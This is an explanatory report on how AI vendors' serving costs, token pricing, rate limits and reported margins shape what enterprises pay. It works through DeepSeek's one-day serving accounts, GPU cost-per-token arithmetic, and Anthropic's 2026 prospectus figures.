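# How AI Vendors' Margins and Serving Costs Shape What Enterprises Pay and How They Ration Use

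## Tokens, serving costs and the margins that vendors report

A large language model is a program that takes in text and generates more text, such as an answer, a summary or computer code. A few companies build the most capable models and sell access to them, including OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Businesses buy that access as subscriptions for their staff or through an API, which lets their own software send requests to a model. Either way, the model runs on chips that the vendor owns or rents, and every answer occupies those chips for a time. Sellers of ordinary office software seldom need to care how much a customer uses the product, but AI vendors do, so they meter use, limit it and change what they charge for it.

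### Training, serving and the cost of one more user

Vendors measure use in tokens. A token is a small piece of text, such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the rule of thumb that 100 tokens make about 75 English words. The count depends on the language and the model, since two models can split the same sentence differently.

Training, the process that produces a model, costs from $1 million to $400 million per model, according to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026), an economic study of token prices. The vendor pays this before the first customer arrives, and the amount doesn't rise with use. Serving, also called inference, means running the finished model to answer requests. It uses chip time, memory and electricity for every token.

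Ordinary software, such as a spreadsheet program, is expensive to write, but one more copy costs almost nothing, so economists class it as an information good. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) restates the standard point that sellers price such goods by value because reproduction costs are near zero and buyers differ widely in what they would pay. A language model stored on a disk is also an information good, but once it is in use, each question it answers adds a serving cost.

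The cost of serving one more user depends on how busy the servers are. To generate each token, a server has to fetch the model's weights (the billions of numbers that training produced) from memory. It processes many users' requests in a batch that shares one fetch. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) likens this to a single warehouse trip that fills many orders. A user who joins a half-empty batch therefore adds little cost. Past a certain batch size, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, and each further user takes chip time that another could have had. When all the chips are full, the vendor has to buy or rent more or make somebody wait, and Du notes that the supply of hardware sets a hard limit on how many it can add.

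### Input, output and cached tokens

Input tokens are the text the customer sends, including the question and any documents, instructions and earlier conversation. Output tokens are the text the model generates, including reasoning tokens, the working that many models produce before the visible answer. OpenAI bills reasoning tokens as output even though the user never sees them, so a two-line reply can cost far more than its length suggests.

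Output tokens cost more than input tokens because the model processes a whole prompt in one parallel pass but generates the answer one token at a time, with a full run of the model for each. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) estimates that, for prompts of modest length, this difference justifies charging about three times as much for output as for input. Actual price lists show a wider gap. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, a ratio of five. OpenAI's rate card for token-billed Enterprise customers has the same ratio for GPT-6 Sol and a ratio of eight for the older GPT-5.3. The estimate of three is rough and more than a year old. The engineering explains why output costs more, but the exact ratio is partly the vendor's decision.

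Cached input is text that the model has already processed and whose intermediate results the vendor has kept. Reusing those results saves most of the work of the parallel pass. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges $5 per million tokens to store text for five minutes and $0.20 per million each time a later request reuses it, a twentieth of the ordinary input price. For Claude Fable 5.2, it charges twice as much as for Opus 5.5 for fresh input and output, but the same $0.20 for reused input. Anthropic could be passing on an engineering saving or trying to attract customers who reuse a lot of text.

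Those customers are mostly running agents. An agent is a model that works through many steps by itself, calling tools such as a file editor or a web search. At each step, the software sends the model the job's whole history. If a coding job starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code, and each step adds 2,000 more, the agent will have processed about 2.95 million input tokens after 50 steps, although only 108,000 of them were new. Doubling the number of steps raises the total almost fourfold, to 10.9 million.

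At Opus 5.5's list prices, the input for the 50-step job costs $11.80 without caching and about $1.11 with it, of which $0.57 is for rereading old text. If the agent writes 500 tokens per step, output adds $0.50. A short chat question to the same model, with 300 tokens in and 500 out, costs about one cent.

Measurements support this arithmetic. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on eight models on 500 real software problems, running each problem four times per model. The agents used roughly 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-round chat about code and 3,500 times as many as a single-round reasoning problem. These ratios are best read as orders of magnitude, because the chats came from a 2023 collection and newer models have replaced all eight. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the paper examined more closely, cached input was the largest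 cost in every phase of the work, even though each cached token was cheap.

The same experiment showed that these bills are hard to predict. On average, the most expensive of four attempts at the same problem cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. Accuracy levelled off at middling cost, so spending more brought little improvement. When Bai and colleagues asked the agents to estimate their own use beforehand, the estimates correlated only weakly to moderately with actual use (0.39 at best) and tended to be too low. The contract determines whether the vendor or the customer bears that uncertainty.

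### Three margins

A margin is the share of revenue left after subtracting some set of costs, and reports about AI companies use at least three different sets. A hypothetical vendor with revenue of 100 might spend 30 on running models for paying users, 20 on running them for free users, and 60 on training and staff.

| Margin | Costs subtracted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compute margin | Serving paying users (30) | 70% |
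| Gross margin | Serving all users (30 + 20) | 50% |
| Operating margin | Everything (30 + 20 + 60) | −10% |

Compute margin, the narrowest measure, is what remains of revenue after the cost of running models for paying users. Muppidi uses the term this way in *OpenAI Is Getting More Efficient at Running Its AI, Internal Financials Show*. Gross margin subtracts all the direct costs of providing the service, but whether those include the cost of serving free users depends on the accounting. If the invented vendor books the 20 it spends on free users as marketing, because it sees them as future customers, its gross margin rises from 50% to 70% with no change in the business. This ambiguity affects real figures. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) infer that one press report of OpenAI's marketing spending included the cost of serving free users and another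 did not. They give 70% to 80% as the typical gross margin of software businesses. Operating margin subtracts all the costs of running the company, including research.

Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* that Anthropic's compute costs were 58% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Readers cannot calculate any of the three margins from that figure without knowing how much of the computing went to training and how much to free users.

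The invented vendor has a negative operating margin, but whether it should discourage use depends on how it charges. Suppose it sells another 10 of metered use at the same compute margin. Its serving costs rise by 3 and its loss shrinks from 10 to 3, so it has a reason to sell more tokens, provided it has the chips. Now suppose instead that its customers pay a flat subscription and double their use. Revenue stays at 100, serving costs rise from 30 to 60, and the loss grows from 10 to 40, so the vendor has a reason to impose limits.

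### Ways to charge

Vendors use five main ways of charging, often several of them in one contract.

| Way to charge | What the customer pays | Who bears the risk of heavy use |
|---|---|---|
| Seat | A fixed monthly price for each named user | The vendor, up to the use that the plan includes |
| Request | A price for each message or task | The vendor for long requests, the customer for many |
| Token | A rate for each million input, cached and output tokens | The customer |
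| Credit | A prepaid balance that use draws down | The customer, whose work may stop at zero |
| Committed spend | A promised total over the contract, normally for a discount | The customer, who bears the risk of light use as well |

A flat price per seat works when users cost similar amounts to serve. Suppose the invented vendor sells ten seats at 10 each. Nine users cost 1 each to serve, and the tenth runs agents all day and costs 21. The compute margin is still 70%, but the vendor loses 11 on the tenth user while earning 9 on each of the others. Bai and colleagues argue that subscriptions suit chat products because a typical user consumes a bounded number of tokens, and that this assumption fails for agents.

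According to Anthropic's *How am I billed for my Enterprise plan?*, the seat fee on a new Enterprise plan covers access but no usage, and Anthropic bills all tokens separately at API rates. For a company with 500 such seats, the share of the bill that is fixed depends on how its staff use the service.

When a vendor charges per message, the customer bears the risk of sending more messages and the vendor bears the risk of longer ones. A message with a long document attached costs the vendor much more than a one-line question, but the customer pays the same price for both. OpenAI's token-billed Enterprise agreements replace per-message rates with per-token rates, so the customer pays for the length of messages as well as their number. The list price is the published rate before any discount. On Anthropic's rate card, a temporary promotion does not change the list price.

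Credits and committed spend change when customers pay. On Anthropic's self-serve Enterprise plan, customers buy credits in advance and the whole organisation draws on one balance, so a single heavy user can halt everybody's work until an administrator buys more. Customers who sign through Anthropic's sales staff get a monthly invoice instead, so a heavy user increases the bill without interrupting anyone's work. Redress Compliance, a consultancy that negotiates software licences, describes a spending commitment as a minimum that buys a discount, which is good value only if the customer would have spent the money anyway.

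### Ways to ration

Price is one way to hold down use. The alternatives differ in who sets the limit and whose money it protects.

A rate limit is a vendor's cap on the requests or tokens a customer can use in a given period. Customers who exceed it face delays or failed requests. The limit applies to API customers who pay for every token, so it cannot be meant to stop them from using more than they have paid for. Anthropic sorts API customers into Start, Build and Scale tiers with rising limits, and asks those who need more to contact its sales team.

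A plan allowance is the amount of use that a seat includes, and it caps the vendor's loss on a flat price. More expensive seats have larger allowances. OpenAI's *Managing billing and seats in ChatGPT Business* lists a Premium seat at $100 to $125 a month, with more use than a Standard seat and no five-hour limit. The rules for use beyond the allowance matter as much as its size. According to Anthropic's help pages, employers on its older seat-based plans can buy usage credits so that staff can continue past the allowance. The employer then pays a flat price up to the allowance and a usage-based price beyond it, so the risk of heavy use passes from the vendor to the employer once staff exceed the allowance.

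Employers set their own caps. Administrators on Anthropic's Enterprise plans can limit spending for the whole organisation and for each user, and the lower limit applies. Anthropic also tells administrators how many "member-days" staff lost to these limits in the month. A cap protects the employer's budget but leaves staff with unfinished work and the vendor with less revenue than it would probably have liked.

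Companies can ration use more gently by making a cheaper model the default, because nobody has to stop using AI. The savings can be large, since GPT-6 Astra costs 100 times as much per token as GPT-6 Luna on OpenAI's rate card. Jue Wang, a consultant at Bain & Company, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad*) that many users turn to Anthropic's costly Opus models even to write emails. IDC, a market-research firm, claims in *The Token Is the New Budget Line* (2026) that matching each task to a model of suitable size cuts the cost per token by 30% to 60%. The total bill may not fall, though, if the smaller model needs more tokens or more attempts.

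Defaults can also set how long a model reasons before it answers, which changes the number of tokens but not the price per token. Gundogan, Turkmen and Bastopcu (2026), in *Keep, Customize, or Exit*, model this as a game in which the vendor picks a price and a default amount of reasoning, and the user accepts the default, changes it or leaves. In their model, the default changes the amount of reasoning only if users value the convenience of not choosing. A user who tunes every setting will choose the same amount whatever the default is. A default should therefore restrain a casual user far more than an engineer with a large agent workload, even though the engineer spends more.

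### Where a price or a limit comes from

A given price or limit can result from serving cost, scarce capacity, a few heavy users, or the vendor's freedom to set prices. These four causes can look alike on an invoice, but each leaves different evidence.

If serving cost is the cause, prices should vary between kinds of use roughly in line with costs, and should fall as serving gets cheaper. A shortage of chips gives a vendor reason to limit even profitable customers, especially at busy hours, and to relax the limits when new hardware arrives. Heavy users are a problem when prices are flat. A limit aimed at them should leave most subscribers unaffected, and a vendor that switches to metered pricing should no longer need it. Causes can also combine. For example, a few subscribers who run agents overnight do more damage when chips are short.

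The vendor's freedom to set prices is the hardest to establish, because outsiders seldom know its costs. One sign is a price that drops when a rival appears. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 cost $15 per million input tokens when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model, R1, at $0.55 in early 2025. Du takes this gap as proof that the premium for reasoning reflected market power, since no firm could profitably charge so little if reasoning were inherently expensive. The gap does not prove this, because R1 may have been cheaper to run, and DeepSeek may have accepted a thin margin or a loss to win customers. Du also finds, across 18 models, that a 1% higher training cost goes with a 0.43% higher token price. This fits equally well with vendors recovering their training costs and with costlier models being better ones, for which customers will pay more.

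## DeepSeek's published figures: what it costs to serve a model

AI companies rarely publish the costs of running their models, so outsiders usually have to estimate them from prices. DeepSeek's *Day 6*, a technical note published online on 1 March 2025, is an exception. It covers 24 hours of serving V3 and R1, DeepSeek's two latest models at the time, starting at noon China time on 27 February. Newer models and chips have since overtaken the ones in the note, but it gives enough detail for readers to redo the arithmetic.

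### One day's accounts

DeepSeek ran both models on Nvidia's H800 chips, in servers (nodes) of eight chips each. Serving the models took an average of 226.75 nodes. DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 per chip-hour, or $16 per node-hour, which comes to $87,072 for the day. It did not report what the chips actually cost.

In those 24 hours, the models took in 608 billion input tokens, 342 billion (56.3%) of them from the cache, and generated 168 billion output tokens. DeepSeek then calculated the revenue it would have earned if it had sold every token at R1's list price.

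| Tokens | Billions | R1 price per million | Revenue at that price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 342 | $0.14 | $47,880 |
| Fresh input | 266 | $0.55 | $146,300 |
| Output | 168 | $2.19 | $367,920 |
| Total | 776 | | $562,100 |

DeepSeek's own total is $562,027. The small difference arises because the published token counts are round numbers.

Subtracting the cost from DeepSeek's total revenue leaves a profit of $474,955. DeepSeek divided this profit by the cost to get a "cost profit margin" of 545%. The Decoder reported that figure as a theoretical profit margin, which is easy to mistake for a margin on revenue. The profit is 84.5% of revenue.

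The 84.5% margin is based on theoretical revenue. DeepSeek wrote that its actual revenue was "substantially lower" because V3 was much cheaper than R1, the website and app were free, and customers got a discount at night. It did not publish the actual figure. DeepSeek needed to collect 15.5% of the theoretical revenue to cover the rent on its chips, and outsiders cannot tell whether it did. The accounts also leave out the costs of training, research and staff.

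### Cost per million tokens

The general formula is short:

cost per million tokens = hourly cost of the chips ÷ millions of tokens they produce per hour

DeepSeek's 1,814 chips cost $3,628 an hour and generated 7 billion output tokens an hour, so a million output tokens cost about $0.52. That figure assigns the whole cost to output tokens, including the cost of processing input. Dividing a day's cost by all 776 billion input and output tokens processed that day gives $0.11 per million. Cost estimates are therefore comparable only if they count the same tokens.

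DeepSeek processed input and generated output on separate nodes, so we can use its throughput figures to calculate the cost of each. An input node processed about 73,700 tokens per second, including cached ones, and an output node generated about 14,800 tokens per second. At $16 per node-hour, that is $0.06 per million input tokens and $0.30 per million output tokens.

At these throughput rates, the day's input would have needed about 2,290 node-hours and the output about 3,150. The total is within 0.1% of the 5,442 node-hours that DeepSeek charged to serving, so the rates must be averages that already include slack periods on the nodes in service. Processing input accounted for about 42% of the cost. If cached tokens cost nothing to reuse, each million uncached input tokens cost about $0.14.

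R1's list prices were several times these costs, so if $2 was a fair rent, DeepSeek made money on every token it sold at list price. Du's comparison of R1 with OpenAI's far more expensive o1 had left open whether DeepSeek was selling R1 at a loss.

### What moves the cost

The number of users who share a chip has the largest effect. *Inference economics of language models* gives a formula for the simplest case, a short conversation with a model that fits on one chip:

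chip time per token = the larger of W ÷ (b × B) and 2N ÷ C

W is the size of the model's weights in bytes, b is the number of requests in the batch, and B is the number of bytes the chip can read from memory per second. N is the number of weights, and C is the number of arithmetic operations the chip can do per second. The first term is each request's share of the time to fetch the weights, and the second is the time for the arithmetic.

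An Nvidia H100 can read 3.35 trillion bytes per second and perform about 2,000 trillion operations per second. If a model has 70 billion weights of one byte each, the chip takes 21 milliseconds to read them all. At $2 an hour for the chip, a million output tokens cost $11.60 with one user, $0.39 with 30 users sharing the chip, and $0.04 with 300. With 300 users, the arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights, so adding more users doesn't reduce the cost per token any further.

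DeepSeek's models need even larger batches because they are mixture-of-experts models. Each layer contains 256 blocks of weights, called experts, and sends each token through only eight of them. This reduces the arithmetic, but each expert processes only about one token in 32, so the batch has to be about 32 times larger to keep an expert as busy as if it processed every token. DeepSeek therefore spread the experts over 144 chips for writing and pooled users across those chips. Users received 20 to 22 tokens per second on average, which implies that each writing node had about 700 answers in progress at a time. A host with few customers cannot fill batches of that size, so its tokens cost more even if it rents the same chips at the same price.

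Long conversations limit the batch size. For every token of a conversation, the model keeps intermediate results, known as the KV cache, in memory. Meta's open model Llama 3 70B stores about 164,000 numbers per token. At one byte each, a conversation of 5,000 tokens takes up 0.8 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, and the model in the example fills 70 of them, so only about 12 such conversations fit. The cost is then about $1.10 per million output tokens instead of $0.04.

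Eight H100s can hold one copy of the weights and nearly 700 of these conversations, which lowers the ideal cost to about $0.15, ignoring delays between the chips. If the conversations grow to 50,000 tokens each, only about 70 fit and the cost rises to about $1.50. DeepSeek's output tokens had an average context of 4,989 tokens. The research firm SemiAnalysis now uses recorded coding-agent sessions as a test, and their median input is 140,000 tokens, according to its *InferenceX Articles*. Newer designs compensate by storing less, with DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April 2026, needing only about 5 kilobytes per token.

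Without cached input, DeepSeek would have needed about 2,950 more node-hours, raising the day's cost by 54%, or roughly $47,000. The saving can be much larger for agents. According to SemiAnalysis, up to 99.2% of the input in its median coding session could come from cache.

Idle chips cost as much to rent as busy ones. DeepSeek used up to 278 nodes for serving during the day and moved the spare ones to research and training at night. Its published serving costs include only the nodes in use for serving. A host with no other work for its chips would have paid for all 278 nodes around the clock, or $106,752 a day. Its cost would have been $0.64 per million output tokens instead of $0.52, and its theoretical margin would have been 81%.

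Faster responses also cost more to serve. A smaller batch finishes each pass sooner, so every user gets tokens faster, but fewer users share the cost of the chip. In one configuration that SemiAnalysis measured, raising each user's speed from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut the chip's total output from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second, so each token cost about thirty times as much. Splitting the model over more chips also makes it faster, but only up to a point. The chips have to exchange results several times in every layer, and *Inference economics of language models* shows that the delays from these exchanges eventually outweigh the time saved.

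*Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* and *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300*, two pages from SemiAnalysis's ongoing benchmark, InferenceX, give the cost at each speed. The H200 is an improved H100, and the B300 belongs to the next generation.

| Tokens per second for each user | R1 on H200, cost per million tokens | V4 Pro on B300, cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | $0.24 | $0.007 |
| 50 | $0.34 | $0.009 |
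| 75 | $0.52 | $0.056 |
| 100 | $1.36 | $0.075 |
| 200 | no result | $0.14 |

The figures in the table are comparable only within each column. Both columns count input and output tokens together, but the R1 test used single questions of 8,000 tokens with answers of 1,000. The costs in the second column look so low because the V4 Pro test used agent sessions, in which nearly all the input can come from the cache.

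These figures help in judging the "fast modes" that vendors sell. *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Anthropic charged six times the normal price for a faster version of Opus, and classes it as a higher-margin product. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) implies that fast modes run at roughly 100 tokens per second. Going from 50 to 100 tokens per second raised the cost fourfold for R1 and eightfold for V4 Pro. Anthropic uses different models and chips, but most of its sixfold price could go toward the extra cost of serving tokens faster.

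### The same arithmetic on 2026 hardware

New chips rent for more per hour but produce far more tokens. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — GB200 NVL72 vs H100 Performance per Dollar* compares the same model on an H100 and on Nvidia's GB200, which links 72 chips in one rack. At 54 tokens per second per user, a million tokens cost $0.59 on the H100 and $0.082 on the GB200. The GB200 costs about 60% more per hour, at $1.86 against $1.17, so these figures imply that it produces about eleven times as many tokens per hour. At 54 tokens per second, a token costs about seven times as much on the H100 as on the GB200, and at 100 tokens per second it costs about twenty times as much.

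These ratios may overstate the newer systems' advantage. A similar comparison, SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — GB300 NVL72 vs H200 Performance per Dollar*, notes that when a set-up uses separate chips for reading and writing, tokens are divided by the number of chips in only one group. The costs of these set-ups are therefore not directly comparable with those of set-ups in which every chip does both jobs.

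Better software has lowered costs on hardware that vendors already own. Nishball and colleagues report that three techniques together raised R1's throughput on a B300 from about 1,000 to about 14,000 tokens per second. The techniques were processing prompts separately from generating output, spreading the experts over many chips, as DeepSeek had done, and drafting several tokens at once. Cost estimates therefore go out of date even when vendors buy no new chips.

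*DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) puts the cost of serving V4 Pro on Nvidia's GB300 by June 2026 at $0.156 per million output tokens, at 50 tokens per second for each user. The nearest equivalent in DeepSeek's 2025 accounts is the $0.30 for generating output alone. V4 Pro therefore cost about half as much to serve as R1, even though it has 1.6 trillion weights to R1's 671 billion and users received tokens more than twice as fast. Part of the drop comes from accounting, because SemiAnalysis based its figure on the cost of owning chips in bulk, while DeepSeek used a rental price.

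Nvidia's next system, Vera Rubin, should lower costs further, but estimates of the gain vary widely. Ibarra and colleagues put its cost at $3.57 per chip-hour, compared with $1.84 for the GB200. They find it about 1.5 times cheaper per output token at speeds up to 100 tokens per second, and three times cheaper at 200. Their figures rely on early, unverified tests of R1 by the cloud company CoreWeave. Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* advertises a cost per token up to 35 times lower than the GB300's for agent sessions on V4 Pro. Such ratios can become very large when the comparison uses a speed that the older system can barely reach, as Ibarra and colleagues saw with the GB300 at 300 tokens per second.

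Many vendors also have to use older or weaker chips. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) reports 4,670 output tokens per second from eight H20s, weaker chips that Nvidia designed for China. At the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed for its H800s, a million output tokens would cost $0.95, six times the GB300 figure. An H20 may well rent for less than $2 an hour.

The hourly cost of a chip depends on both the market and engineering. SemiAnalysis estimates that retail customers pay $4.25 an hour for a B300 that costs a very large owner $2.26. Nishball and colleagues report that rents on one-year contracts for the ageing H100 rose 40% from their low in October 2025 to the spring of 2026. When chips are scarce, the cost per token can rise for a vendor that rents them even as its software improves, so scarcity and serving cost are hard to separate.

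### Estimates for closed models

DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so anybody with enough chips can measure what the models cost to run. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their weights closed and do not say how large their models are, so an outsider has to guess the size before estimating the throughput.

Goedecke's *AI inference is obviously profitable* estimates that serving a model with 70 billion weights costs about $1 per million output tokens. OpenAI charges $4.50 for the same number from its small GPT-5.4-mini. The estimate assumes that the model runs on four Nvidia A100s, an older chip, which together produce 2 million tokens an hour and are always busy. The chips cost about $80,000 in total and last five years, which works out to $1.80 an hour, and power and cooling add roughly $0.26 an hour.

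*The Real Cost of an AI Token* estimates a cost of $1.33 per million output tokens, based on one H100 at $1.92 an hour generating 400 tokens per second. It applies this figure to Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, on the guess that Opus has about 70 billion weights. At Opus 4.8's price of $25 per million output tokens, the margin on output would be 95%.

A different guess gives a very different margin. Suppose that Opus 4.8 puts each token through 650 billion weights, writes three tokens per pass, and runs on Amazon's Trainium 2 chips at $1.23 an hour and 60% to 70% of their rated speed. Suppose also that conversations average half a million tokens, with 160 kilobytes of memory for each token. A million output tokens would then cost about $9 and a million fresh input tokens about $0.57. At list prices of $25 for output and $5 for input, the vendor would make money on both, with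 a 64% margin on output. The output cost would be nearly seven times the estimate in *The Real Cost of an AI Token*.

Goedecke also argues from market prices. Any company can download V4 Pro and sell access to it, so a host that charged far more than its costs would lose customers to a cheaper one. V4 Pro's market price of about $0.87 per million output tokens should therefore be close to the cost of serving it. Claude Opus 5.5 has a list price of $20, about 23 times as much. Unless it also costs about 23 times as much to serve, much of its price is margin.

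Some evidence suggests that hosting prices stay near cost. *Inference economics of language models* found that hosts charged less than twice the chip rent for two Llama 3 models. V4 Pro's price of $0.87, however, is more than five times the cost that Shan and colleagues measured on the GB300. Idle hours, older chips, higher rents and profit could contribute to the gap. A host might also sell below cost. *The Real Cost of an AI Token* speculates that DeepSeek benefits from subsidised electricity or from the trading profits of its parent, a hedge fund, but has no direct evidence of either.

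Estimating closed models' serving costs from those of open models is less reliable. Goedecke concedes that nobody outside the AI companies really knows how large their models are. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs* shows that even knowing a model's size would not be enough to determine its cost. On the B300, at 50 tokens per second for each user, the Chinese model Kimi K3 cost $0.103 per million tokens and V4 Pro cost $0.011. Kimi K3 cost nine times as much with less than twice as many weights. On the GB300, it cost only three and a half times as much. Qwen3.5 has a quarter of V4 Pro's weights but still cost slightly more on the B300, perhaps because its weights were stored at higher precision in that test.

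A closed model could therefore cost ten times as much to serve as V4 Pro without being ten times as large. If Opus 5.5 costs ten times as much, and V4 Pro costs roughly $0.87 per million output tokens, Anthropic would spend about $8.70 per million output tokens and keep more than half of the list price. The comparison with open models makes it unlikely that Anthropic loses money on tokens at list price, but it isn't precise enough to show whether the margin is 55% or 90%.

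Cheap open models also don't necessarily force vendors of closed models to lower their prices. Nishball and colleagues argue that Kimi K2.6, at $4 per million output tokens, put very little pressure on the price of Opus, at $25, because open models were still noticeably worse at real office work. If they are right, competition leads hosts of open models to pass savings in serving costs on to users, while Anthropic can choose how much of its savings to pass on.

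## Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts: what the vendors earn

Comparisons with open models suggest that Anthropic likely profits on tokens sold at list price, but its margin could be anywhere from 55% to 90%. The company's own accounts narrow that range. On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published a Form S-1, the prospectus American companies must file before selling shares to the public, and a week later it amended the filing to add third-quarter results. The share sale in November raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI has also filed for a share sale, but Parekh (2026), in *AI*, does not expect it until next year. Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's finances still comes from press reports.

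### Revenue, computing and the operating result

Anthropic's largest expense, compute and infrastructure, covers the chips that train new models as well as those that serve customers. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile that draws on the filing, gives revenue for each quarter of 2026 and compute expense for the third. The other figures in the table follow from the second quarter's ratio of revenue to compute expense, 2.08, and from half-year and nine-month totals.

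| | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.73bn | $11.56bn | $16.96bn |
| Compute and infrastructure | $3.39bn | $5.56bn | $9.86bn |
| Other operating costs | $3.01bn | $5.03bn | $7.66bn |
| Operating result | −$1.67bn | +$0.97bn | −$0.57bn |
| Compute per dollar of revenue | $0.72 | $0.48 | $0.58 |

A year earlier, Anthropic was spending far more on compute than its customers paid it. Parekh puts compute spending at $2.51 per dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025, when revenue was $376 million. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports a revenue-to-compute ratio of 0.69 for the last quarter of 2025, which implies spending of about $1.45 per dollar of revenue. In May 2026, Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic expected to spend 56 cents per dollar of revenue in the second quarter, but it spent 48.

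One probable reason is that Anthropic arranges much of its computing ahead of demand. When customers suddenly use more, revenue rises at once, but compute costs rise only as new capacity arrives. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was 1,368% higher than a year earlier, while its compute costs were 300% higher.

In the third quarter, Anthropic's operating result went from a $974 million profit to a $567 million loss. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion, but compute costs rose by $4.3 billion and other costs by $2.6 billion. In its amended prospectus, Anthropic blames the loss on two items, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). It spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term commitments, which cost "significantly more" than its multi-year contracts. It also booked $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that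 matches employees' donations.

Without the donation charge, Anthropic would have reported an operating profit of $1.4 billion for the quarter. In July, *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) had forecast a profit of more than $1 billion, which was correct only if the donations are excluded.

Short-term computing did more to reduce the underlying margin. The adjusted operating margin that Anthropic publishes, which excludes stock-based pay and charitable charges, fell from 19% to 15%. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that adjusted profit still rose slightly, from about $2.2 billion to $2.5 billion.

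The accounts allow a rough estimate of the premium for renting compute at short notice. Short-term commitments made up $5.0 billion, or half, of the quarter's computing bill. If compute had stayed at 48 cents per dollar of revenue, the bill would have been about $1.7 billion lower. If the premium caused that whole difference, the same short-term capacity would have cost $3.3 billion under long contracts, so Anthropic paid a premium of about 50%. This estimate could be too high if Anthropic also trained more than in the second quarter, or too low if it served each customer more cheaply.

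A single supplier could account for most of the $5.0 billion. According to Quartz, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a discount for the first two months while the capacity came online. At full price that is $3.75 billion a quarter. The contract might still count as short-term if Anthropic can cancel it early. *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书*, 许's Chinese account of a SemiAnalysis podcast about the filing, reports that the analysts described some of Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX and the large cloud companies as cancellable at almost any time, with only 90 days' payment committed.

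Anthropic's net loss of $23.3 billion for the third quarter has little to do with the cost of running models. About $21.9 billion of it came from convertible notes and similar instruments. Holders can exchange these notes for shares, so the notes gain value when the company does. Accounting rules treat that gain as the company's loss, though no cash leaves the business. Over the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used.

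### What the 85% margin measures

Shortly after the filing appeared, *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* (Palazzolo), a newsletter from The Information, highlighted a margin much more flattering than any figure in the table. The 85% probably comes from a different line in the accounts. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the cost of revenue for the tokens Anthropic served to customers was $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026. Revenue was $16.28 billion, so this cost was about 15% of revenue, which leaves a margin of 85%.

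The 85% is therefore almost certainly a gross margin that excludes training, research and sales costs. It is an average across everything Anthropic sells, including subscriptions and discounted contracts, and covers the first half of the year, before the expensive third quarter.

The compute line provides a check by setting a floor for Anthropic's margin after serving costs. If Anthropic had used every chip to serve customers, it would still have kept 52% of its revenue after paying for compute in the second quarter and 42% in the third. Some of the chips were training models, so the margin after serving costs alone must have been higher.

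For the first half as a whole, the floor is 45%. The gap between 45% and 85% is computing for training and research, about $6.5 billion if the $2.4 billion is all computing. Kahn puts computing and infrastructure for research and development higher, at $9.7 billion. That exceeds total computing costs for the half-year, about $8.9 billion, so it probably includes other research costs such as salaries.

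Anthropic has some freedom in how it divides the total between research and serving customers, because the same chips can do both. A company that assigns more of the chips' cost to research will report a higher gross margin. The floor does not depend on that choice, so it is useful even though it is much less precise.

The 85% gross margin is also very new. Kahn reports that the cost of serving tokens rose 135% in a year, so it must have been about $1.0 billion in the first half of 2025. Revenue then was $1.16 billion, which implies a margin of only 12%. For all of 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated a gross margin of 40% from press reports, with about $2.7 billion spent on serving and $4.1 billion on training.

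许 reports an estimate that would account for most of a drop in the cost of serving from 88 cents per dollar of revenue to 15 within a year. Each megawatt of computing that Anthropic used for serving brought in about $16 million of revenue last year and now brings in more than $60 million. If a megawatt cost the same in both years, that change alone would reduce the cost of serving from 88 cents per dollar of revenue to about 23. The SemiAnalysis analysts credit newer chips, better software and more capable models. A more capable model can attract more valuable work to the same chips.

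### SemiAnalysis's estimates and the cloud companies' share

SemiAnalysis was estimating Anthropic's margins long before the filing. In a May investment memo, Galileo Research (2026) cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Anthropic's gross margin on inference rose from 38% to over 70% while annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $44 billion. SemiAnalysis has put the margin on API sales alone at over 85%. After reading the filing, its analysts estimated the margin at 85% for inference as a whole and nearly 90% for additional revenue.

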